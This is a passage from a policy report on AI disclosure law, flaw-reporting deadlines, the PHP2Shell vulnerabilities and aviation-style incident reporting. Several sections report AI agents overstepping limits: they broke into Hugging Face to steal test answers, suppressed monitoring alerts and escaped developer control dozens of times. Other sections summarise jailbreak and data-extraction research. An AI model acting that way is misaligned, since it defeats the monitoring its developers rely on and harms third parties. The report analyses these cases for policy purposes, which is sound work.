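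OpenAI is an exception to this pattern, because it promises more about loss of control in its legal document than in its voluntary one. The likely reason is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists the same four dangers and asks developers to define risk tiers for them. A regulator that sets minimum contents for such documents can therefore get specific promises from a company that might not have volunteered them. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

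SB 53 requires companies to publish significant changes to their frameworks within 30 days and justify them, so the public will be able to see if OpenAI responds to the accusation by deleting the tiers.

### What companies may black out

Even a specific framework can be hard to use if important parts are missing. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, along with details that could endanger public safety or security. Before the bill became law, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that the trade secret exemption could make it and similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois backfire.

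A trade secret is almost any information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because rivals lack it. Suppose a developer invents a cheap new test for dangerous abilities, which a competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The developer could lawfully black out the whole description of the test. Readers would know that the model had passed a test but could not judge whether the test was any good.

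Companies can also black out passages that are only arguably secret, because usually nobody will challenge the redactions. They have to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as they can without revealing the secret. Three of the four bills, all except California's, let the state's attorney general ask for the full text.

Hattingh proposes that developers should have to publish a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to contest redactions, as American officials already can for hazardous chemicals. He wants the first rule in place early because if states let AI companies expect secrecy now, the companies may be able to resist stricter rules later on constitutional grounds. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under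 a promise of secrecy, because this would take the company's property, but that it could publish data submitted after the promise ended. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument in December 2025, when it sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, claiming in part that the law took xAI's trade secrets.

Hattingh assures developers that they would still choose what to put in a framework and how to word it. That freedom weakens his remedy, because a developer that expects to lose an argument over a redaction can leave the passage out of the framework instead. His proposal would work better alongside rules on what a framework must contain.

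### The break-in that may not have been reportable

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in may not have been one. OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test but injured nobody. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, listing four kinds, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

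The fourth kind needs no injury, but the model must have used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about the test was arguably met, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a sealed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company. Deception is less certain, because the agents broke rules to get the answers but the public facts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

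A regulator would need a detailed report to find out whether the agents had deceived anyone, but OpenAI has to report only if they did. Even then, the report could be little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI would not have to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether earlier incidents had given it any warning.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, even if nobody was hurt. This would produce more reports about incidents that turn out to be trivial. They think that is acceptable if most reports are short and only the most serious are urgent.

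In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Whatever OpenAI's motives, a company that has disclosed an embarrassing incident has good reason to want the law to require the same of its rivals. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that report will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

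The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to support this. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit cites OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

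But OpenAI would probably have faced legal trouble anyway, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it. The attorney general also accuses the company of disclosing too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A rival could conclude from this either that it should report everything promptly or that it should keep fewer records.

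### Duties that begin when a model is released

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Many disclosure duties, including SB 53's main report on each model, begin only at release. Some critics argue that this encourages companies to keep their strongest models internal and use them to write code and do research while outsiders know little about them.

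Disclosure laws give companies an incentive to withhold models, but it is probably small. Suppose a model would earn $300 million a month, and preparing the report costs $3 million and delays the launch by a week. The company loses about $73 million, which it recovers within eight days of sales. It would withhold the model only if the report revealed something very damaging, or if the model were worth more as a secret research tool than as a product, in which case it would have withheld the model even without the law.

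Rushed reporting is a more likely problem. When a company must finish a report before it can launch a model and earn revenue from it, the staff who write the report are under pressure to work quickly and find nothing that needs further study. Arnold and Llerena therefore favour reports at regular intervals that also cover unreleased models, an idea they credit to METR among others. A quarterly report might arrive after the company had already used a dangerous model for weeks. The report can still give useful warning if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it becomes less useful as progress speeds up.

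California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing such information, so federal officials who could act on a warning sent to an Illinois office might not learn of it.

Regular reports can also backfire if they cover only the risk assessments a company chooses to carry out, because the company can then report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for the assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the company that looks hardest for problems doesn't appear to have the most.

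### Protecting organisations that look for faults

An organisation that finds a fault may be worse off than one that never looked, because courts and regulators tend to be harsher on those who knew. This incentive not to look is behind Polinsky and Shavell's prediction that firms will test less if they must publish the results. Lawmakers in other fields have tried to weaken the incentive by protecting organisations that test themselves.

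American fair lending law has had a "self-test privilege" since 1996. A bank might test itself by sending pairs of testers with similar finances, one Black and one white, to ask about a loan, and comparing how its staff treat them. If the results suggest that the bank probably broke the law, regulators and applicants can't obtain them or use them against it, provided the bank takes suitable steps to correct the problem. The bank loses this protection if it publishes the results or uses them in its own defence. It can't keep the test's existence, method or scope secret.

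The repair condition makes the privilege much better than simple secrecy. But the privilege covers only voluntary tests that create new information, so a bank gets no protection for analysing its existing loan files, which is often the most useful way to test a lending algorithm. Checking how a program treated last year's 10,000 real applicants would reveal more than sending in 50 pairs of actors to pose as applicants. The privilege also keeps the results from the public, so it is hard to find out how often banks use it or whether borrowers benefit.

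Researchers know more about environmental law. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them, though it can still recover what they gained by breaking the rules. More than 20 states have also protected companies that audit themselves, by keeping the audits out of court or granting immunity for violations the companies report.

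In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that self-reported violations, many of which concerned paperwork, tended to be minor compared with those regulators discovered themselves.

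The evidence on actual compliance is mixed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, even though regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. But managers who choose to report may already have decided to clean up, so the programme may have caused only part of the improvement. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied Michigan factories that handled hazardous waste and found that internal audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance.

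These studies suggest that promising leniency would bring in more reports from AI developers, mostly about less serious faults, and that it would work better if the state could also find violations on its own. In New York, by contrast, an employer that posts a bad audit gets no protection from lawsuits, and one that hides it faces little risk of discovery.

### Three gaps in data transparency laws

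Laws on training data have several of these problems at once. Shen and colleagues sort the problems into three gaps. Because of the first, the specification gap, the novelist cannot learn from disclosures under AB 2013 whether a dataset contains her book.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what officials can make companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably act under California's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency rules can cost €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The novelist could sue only if she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is harder to prove than that it copied her book. If the developer discloses honestly, it may help her bring a copyright case worth far more than the penalty for not disclosing.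 Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break the disclosure law to avoid being sued under copyright law.

If officials spend more time checking whether companies have posted the right documents, they have less time to pursue worse conduct. California sets no standard format for the summaries, which makes them slow to check and compare.

The last is the impact gap, where accurate information doesn't change what developers do. A developer could publish a perfect list of its sources and go on using all of them, especially if courts decide that training on copyrighted books is lawful. Closing one gap doesn't close the others. New York's law specifies its impact ratios in detail, and better enforcement would put more of them on employers' websites, but an employer with a ratio of 0.4 could still post it and keep using the tool.

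## What do software security's disclosure rules teach, and do they suit AI models?

New York's and California's laws mainly specify what an organisation must publish. When an outsider finds a fault, someone must also decide who hears about it first and how long everyone else should wait. People in software security have argued about this for decades, because attackers also read published reports of flaws.

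### Secrecy, publication and the deadline

In the 1990s, someone who found a security flaw in a program had two main choices. She could tell only the company that made the program, known as the vendor, and wait for an update that fixed the flaw, known as a patch. Attackers would learn nothing from her, but the vendor could ignore the flaw for years because no customer knew to complain. Or she could publish everything at once, which supporters called full disclosure. Users could then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, and the vendor would be under pressure to act. But attackers would have the details before anyone had a patch.

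In October 2000, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors, adopted a compromise under which it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Some critics thought this was still too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he admitted that CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did.

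CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline and argues against both shortening and removing it. It says large organisations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter deadline would not realistically produce patches sooner. Without a deadline, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore restrains the finder as well as the vendor. Telling the vendor first, and the public after a fix or a deadline, is called coordinated disclosure.

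### One report, from private notice to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular photo program that lets an attacker take over the computer running it. She reports it to CERT/CC, whose staff check whether she is right and decide whether to help. They may decline even a valid report if the flaw is minor or they are short of time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If they accept it, they try to contact the vendor, and the 45 days begin.

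The vendor now has to reproduce the flaw, write a patch and test it. Meanwhile CERT/CC may warn the operators of any critical infrastructure at risk and other companies whose products could contain the same flaw. On day 45 it publishes a description that credits the researcher and includes the vendor's comments, even if the vendor disputes the finding. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

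Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. From 2021 it also gave users time to install the patch: if the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days after the patch before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team had dropped this extra period. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. For the photo program, the default publication dates would be:

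| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 80 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

The current rule is harder on slow vendors than the old one, but if a vendor patches a flaw within three weeks, the details now stay secret for longer, unless the vendor asks Project Zero to publish sooner. From 2028, if a vendor still takes 80 days to release a patch, its users will have no patch for 50 days after the details are published.

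### Does publication speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws disclosed only to them. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones and responded more slowly to flaws CERT/CC had not handled.

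The 137 percent is an increase in the chance that a patch appears at any given moment. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports a chance nearly two and a half times the usual rate. If a secret flaw has a 1 percent chance of getting a patch on any one day, about 26 percent of such flaws will have one after 30 days. If the daily chance rises to 2.37 percent, about 51 percent will.

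The published flaws weren't a random sample, so the comparison could mislead. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted patch times from the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and found that vendors took longer to patch the public flaws. A likely reason is that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those anyway. Arora and colleagues' estimate takes severity into account, which the plot does not, but it could still be too high if the published flaws were also easier to repair. Still, it is plausible that disclosure makes vendors patch faster, and CERT/CC's whole policy depends on that effect.

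### Does publication help attackers?

Some of the same researchers had already tried to measure both sides of the question in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004). The fullest account of the attackers' side is *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), which used records from honeypots, decoy computers that exist only to attract attacks. On average, public flaws with a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined.

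A patch for widely distributed software inevitably discloses something about the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. Users who have not installed the update are then in danger.

*The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws that finders first disclosed only to a limited group. It tracked attacks through alerts from security systems at hundreds of companies. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. In the journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), attacks also reached more of the companies, although the total number of attacks did not change. Attackers struck earlier, when fewer companies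 would have been ready for them. The effect was larger when many flaws were coming out together and security staff were busy.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one on patching, because finders may have published different kinds of flaw in different ways. Alerts also record attempted attacks, which may have failed. Still, instructions for an attack probably help attackers.

### Why both effects can hold

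Publishing a vulnerability pushes vendors to fix it sooner, which shortens the time users are exposed. It also lets attackers exploit the flaw sooner, which makes each day of exposure more dangerous. Whether users are safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the photo program's vendor would take 60 days to patch the flaw if it stayed secret and 31 days if it were public. A few attackers have already found the flaw and break into 2 computers a day. After publication, that rises to 5 a day. Keeping the flaw secret leads to 120 break-ins before the patch, and publishing it immediately leads to 155, so publication backfires even though the patch arrives 29 days sooner. If the vendor finishes by day 45 because the flaw will be published then, there are 90 break-ins.

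Now suppose more attackers already know about the flaw and break into 4 computers a day while it is officially secret. Secrecy without a deadline leads to 240 break-ins and the 45-day deadline to 180, while immediate publication still leads to 155. The example leaves out users who are slow to install the patch, and neither group of researchers measured rates like these. But the best policy depends on how many attackers would find the flaw without help, and AI is changing that number.

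### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Another security firm, Wiz, independently discovered that flaw and a second one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. An attacker could use them to take full control of a web server. Wiz's researchers, quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), wrote that the underlying flaws had existed for decades. Turning them into a working attack took a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, and AI models made this much easier. This took two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

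PHP's maintainers led the work on the patches. Over two months, OpenAI and its partners brought in other companies and governments to prepare defences before attackers knew what to look for. OpenAI has since proposed a similar process for future flaws. Under that proposal, a distributor with early notice might adapt a patch for older versions, and a security firm might write filters to block malicious traffic (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). For PHP, the plan was to release the patches and announce the flaws together, but word of the flaws leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). On the evening of 20 October the maintainers told users to get ready, and the patches followed the next day.

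Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that site owners took hundreds of sites down. Finland closed its public government web services and the Dutch cybersecurity agency closed its own site, according to BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*, which summarises a BBC report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not fix the problem to consider going offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

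The reports of attacks were alarming but mostly concerned attempts. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and mass activity to soon after the patches came out. On 21 October a researcher at the security firm watchTowr told Greig that attackers were using a variety of AI-written tools but that none had succeeded so far. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026). More victims could be discovered later, because Wiz expected attackers to install hidden backdoors, which they can leave unused for months.

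The attempts on 17 October came three days before the flaws became widely known. Someone may have found the flaws independently, or word may have leaked from the companies given early notice. Some of the traffic could also have come from defenders testing their own protections. OpenAI's plan for future cases takes the risk of leaks into account. It would base early notice on how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret, and the maintainers would make the final decision.

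Disclosure does not seem to have backfired here. Two teams with AI tools had found the same old flaw within a couple of months, so attackers would probably have found it before long, and no site would have had a patch or a filter. The leak made the last day chaotic, and closing public services causes harm. But Cloudflare, which protects many large websites, had its filters running by 3 a.m. GMT on 21 October. Sites running PHP 8.1 or older were worse off, because the maintainers no longer release updates for those versions. Owners of those sites had to upgrade in a hurry, rely on someone else's repair or switch the site off.

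### Do fixed deadlines still make sense?

On 22 August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software that many web servers use, proposed a repair to a flaw in public, as open-source developers normally do. Within minutes, his own server's logs showed someone testing for that flaw (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He then found that his AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. This is one maintainer's experience, but it is worrying for policies that release a little information early. In July 2025, for example, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. A product's name reveals much less than a description of the flaw, but attackers can still use it to decide where to search.

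The people who set deadlines have drawn similar conclusions. Silvanovich argues that 30 days of silence after a patch no longer protects anyone, since attackers can reconstruct the flaw from the patch almost at once. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. Anthropic has seen a growing number of cases where someone else finds the same flaw.

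The risk that attackers will find the same flaw supports shorter deadlines. If they have a 1 percent chance each week of finding a particular flaw, they have a 12 percent chance of finding it within thirteen weeks, roughly the old 90-day limit. If the weekly chance is 10 percent, they have a 75 percent chance of finding it within thirteen weeks, and cutting the limit to four weeks reduces that to 34 percent. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic has published a rediscovery rate with its new policy, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is about right or still too long.

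A shorter deadline helps only if vendors can meet it. When Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports, they worried that an immediate cut would expose unpatched flaws to attackers. They also warned that a vendor facing an impossible deadline might stop trying, or might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others. That last outcome would be a familiar kind of backfire, in which effort shifts to whatever an outsider is counting. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages. Anthropic will include a patch with its reports where it can, and will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

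Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that the speed of AI cannot override a process that depends on people trusting one another. The PHP case partly supports this, since several organisations had to keep a secret for weeks. It also shows that a single leak can undo that trust.

Deadlines also become less effective if the people who set them don't keep to them. When Anthropic announced its new limits, it admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

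Projects could also stop keeping less serious flaws secret. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now ask people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), the security researcher Josh Bressers recommends this to other projects because their maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. PHP's maintainers made a related choice when they found a third PHP2Shell flaw, leaving the repair for a routine release. The flaw needed what they called "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

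Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect when a flaw is disclosed, because it does not change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but the expected harm is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage. If a flaw can do little damage, saving the maintainers' time may matter more than keeping the flaw secret.

### Why AI models are harder to repair

The new rules cover flaws that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI find in other people's software. The same process suits faults in their own AI models less well, because it depends on someone being able to write a patch.

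An engineer can usually trace a flaw in ordinary software to particular lines of code, change them and check that the attack no longer works. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no one can point to the few that cause a given fault. The developer can train the model further or add a filter that checks its inputs and outputs. Either fix may stop the reported attacks but miss similar ones, and either may make the model refuse harmless requests.

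Nasr, Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They found that ChatGPT could reveal passages memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and published after 90 days, as they would have with a software flaw. But they pointed out that blocking their particular attack was much easier than removing the weakness behind it, because the memorised text was still in the model. After 90 days, a researcher can check whether her attack still works but can't easily tell whether the weakness remains.

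Developers can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. They can release a better version, but anyone may keep the old one, as many website owners keep old versions of PHP.

A fault may also affect several companies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed ways around the safety training of freely available models and found that the same methods worked on other companies' commercial chatbots, though much less often on Anthropic's than on OpenAI's. They warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Telling only one developer leaves the others' users unprotected, but telling more of them increases the risk of a leak. The finder also cannot know which smaller companies have built products on the affected models.

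Developers may not agree that their model has a fault. Security staff rate software flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, and the PHP flaws scored 9.2. Nobody has a comparable score for a hiring model that favours men or a chatbot that encourages delusions. In the dispute over COMPAS, the critics and the vendor accepted the same figures but disagreed about whether the tool was unfair.

A fault that appears only occasionally can also be hard to reproduce. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 200, a developer who tries the same question 100 times has a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer might then close the report as a mistake.

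Keeping a fault secret until it is repaired is also harder to justify for many AI faults. Secrecy protects people from attackers, but the town's housing program refuses eligible families without any attacker. If an auditor kept quiet about the 60 wrongful refusals a year for 90 days, about 15 more families would lose their money, and hardly anyone would be safer. Giving the council some notice is still useful, because it may be able to correct a mistake in the audit. For bias, a few weeks should be enough. If a fault would help someone make a weapon, however, there may never be a patch good enough to make the details safe to publish.

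### Reporting faults in models

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, adapt the software process to these difficulties. They want developers to extend the model card so that it states what the model is supposed to do and which faults outsiders may report. A flaw is then a gap between the model's behaviour and the developer's description, which reporters and developers can both cite when they disagree. The list of reportable faults can grow as people discover new kinds. Automated checks would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

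*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial of this approach at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In August 2024, 495 people there looked for faults in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, and participants earned money if they showed that the model's documentation needed to change. Developers can make such corrections quickly even when they cannot repair the model. A correction may stop a hospital or school from using the model for the wrong purpose, but it does not help people whose hospital already uses it. A developer could also avoid reports by promising very little in the documentation, a weakness shared by California's safety frameworks. An independent panel would matter most with a developer that has more to lose than a nonprofit institute does.

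One of the three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) is a standard report form that asks for the system's version, a description of the fault, the policy it breaks, how often it occurs and whom it affects. A report that a chatbot gave bad advice in 5 of 1,000 attempts is much harder to dismiss than a single screenshot, and it lets the developer check the rate again after a repair.

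They also propose that developers accept reports on a broad range of faults, including bias, and promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The third proposal is a central body that would pass each report to every developer, supplier and user it may concern, as CERT/CC does for software. The person who found a fault would not have to guess who is affected, but the central body would hold a list of unrepaired faults that attackers would want to steal.

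### Safe harbour for outside testers

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who test or report in good faith from punishment or lawsuits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) distinguishes a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, from a technical one, which is a promise not to close a tester's account. The technical kind matters because a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will produce dangerous material looks much like someone who wants the material. A promise not to sue would not have saved New York University's Ad Observatory, because Facebook only had to close the researchers' accounts to stop the project.

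American security researchers have had some official protection since May 2022, when the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the main computer crime law to charge people for good-faith research. The policy covers research on security flaws, so someone who tests a model for racial bias can't be sure it applies to her. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and similar faults.

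Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on the most powerful models and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The controls a cautious developer adds in response could also restrict researchers who use a model to look for flaws in other software, as Calif did. This differs from testing the model itself, but the same researcher may well do both.

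Safe harbours carry the risk that an attacker will claim to be a researcher. They therefore usually come with conditions, such as not harming users, not collecting more private data than necessary and reporting the fault before publishing it. Companies can also vet people in advance, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals. But a company that chooses its own testers can leave out its critics, and a volunteer in another country may find it hard to get approval.

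### What companies have adopted

AI companies have most readily adopted bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2025 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for finding a general way around certain safeguards. That October Google launched a bounty for its AI products with a top reward of $30,000. It excluded jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety rules, and asked people to report them through the products themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety faults, which also excluded general jailbreaks. These programs are narrower than the reporting that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and someone who finds that a model treats two groups of people differently may have nowhere suitable to send the evidence.

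There has been some progress on safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can choose to make to good-faith AI testers. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have far better access than any bounty hunter, but only a handful of organisations have agreements for that kind of access.

Shared notification exists mainly among the largest developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. That could help when one attack works on several members' models. The agreement does not include smaller developers, independent researchers, or the people who buy products built on the models. State incident reporting laws do not replace shared notification, because they apply once a serious incident occurs and send the information to officials.

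OpenAI's response to the PHP flaws came closer to what Longpre and colleagues have in mind, with maintainers, security companies and governments involved before publication. But that response, like Anthropic's new deadlines, concerned ordinary software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers of other organisations' software 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, but this deadline does not apply to Anthropic when an outsider reports a fault in Claude.

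## What makes repair the more likely response?

AI companies rarely face a deadline for fixing faults reported in their models. Aviation authorities and health departments have spent decades working on disclosure systems meant to lead to repairs. Some of their methods could suit AI, although one of their most famous successes is now in doubt.

### A receipt for admitting a mistake

In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, says the crash led to the first American system for reporting dangerous mistakes. Pilots had little reason to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports.

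Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can describe the mistake on a form and put her name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts remove anything else that could identify her, and if the hazard is urgent they send the anonymous details to the FAA at once. The FAA cannot ask for her report or use it against her. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still rule that she broke the law, but with the receipt she can avoid a fine or suspension.

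A pilot gets this protection only if she broke the rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or mistakes that show she isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

According to the FAA, NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality as of 2021. That record probably matters as much as the rules, because pilots have to believe the promise of confidentiality before they send a report. However, the reports can't be used to measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to send them and fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

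In California, by contrast, the attorney general cited OpenAI's own reports when suing the company. Aviation's rules would probably not have protected OpenAI, since the Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident than a near miss. Those rules would be a better model for protecting an engineer who wants to report that an agent almost escaped.

### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen. Although the disclosure informed the public about old incidents, it backfired as a way of finding dangers because the authority learned less about new ones.

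In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers didn't report their mistakes, and parliament took up the problem. A law that came into force in August 2001 made reporting compulsory and banned officials from disclosing the reports. It also protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, unless the case involved an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

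Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). It is hard to tell which part of the law contributed most to these increases, because the duty to report, the confidentiality and the protection from punishment all took effect together. The controllers' employer also set up a department to investigate the reports and tell each reporter its findings.

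Reports of two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow in Danish airspace rose from 15 to between 40 and 50 within a year. Controllers surely had not become that much more careless in that time, so they must have left most of these incidents unreported before. More reporting did not necessarily make flying safer, and a journalist who saw only the two totals could have concluded that it had become much more dangerous. Counts of AI incidents will be just as easy to misread when a new law or a promise of protection brings in more reports.

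The best evidence of actual improvement concerns runways. The early reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and in autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign to prevent this. It recorded 23 such incidents involving private pilots in 2002 and 52 in 2003, then 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The fall could also reflect less flying or less reporting, although pilots in general had not grown tired of reporting, since the total stayed at around 3,700 reports a year. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the authority had no comparison group and much of the problem came from a single airport with a complicated layout.

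### When nobody acts on the reports

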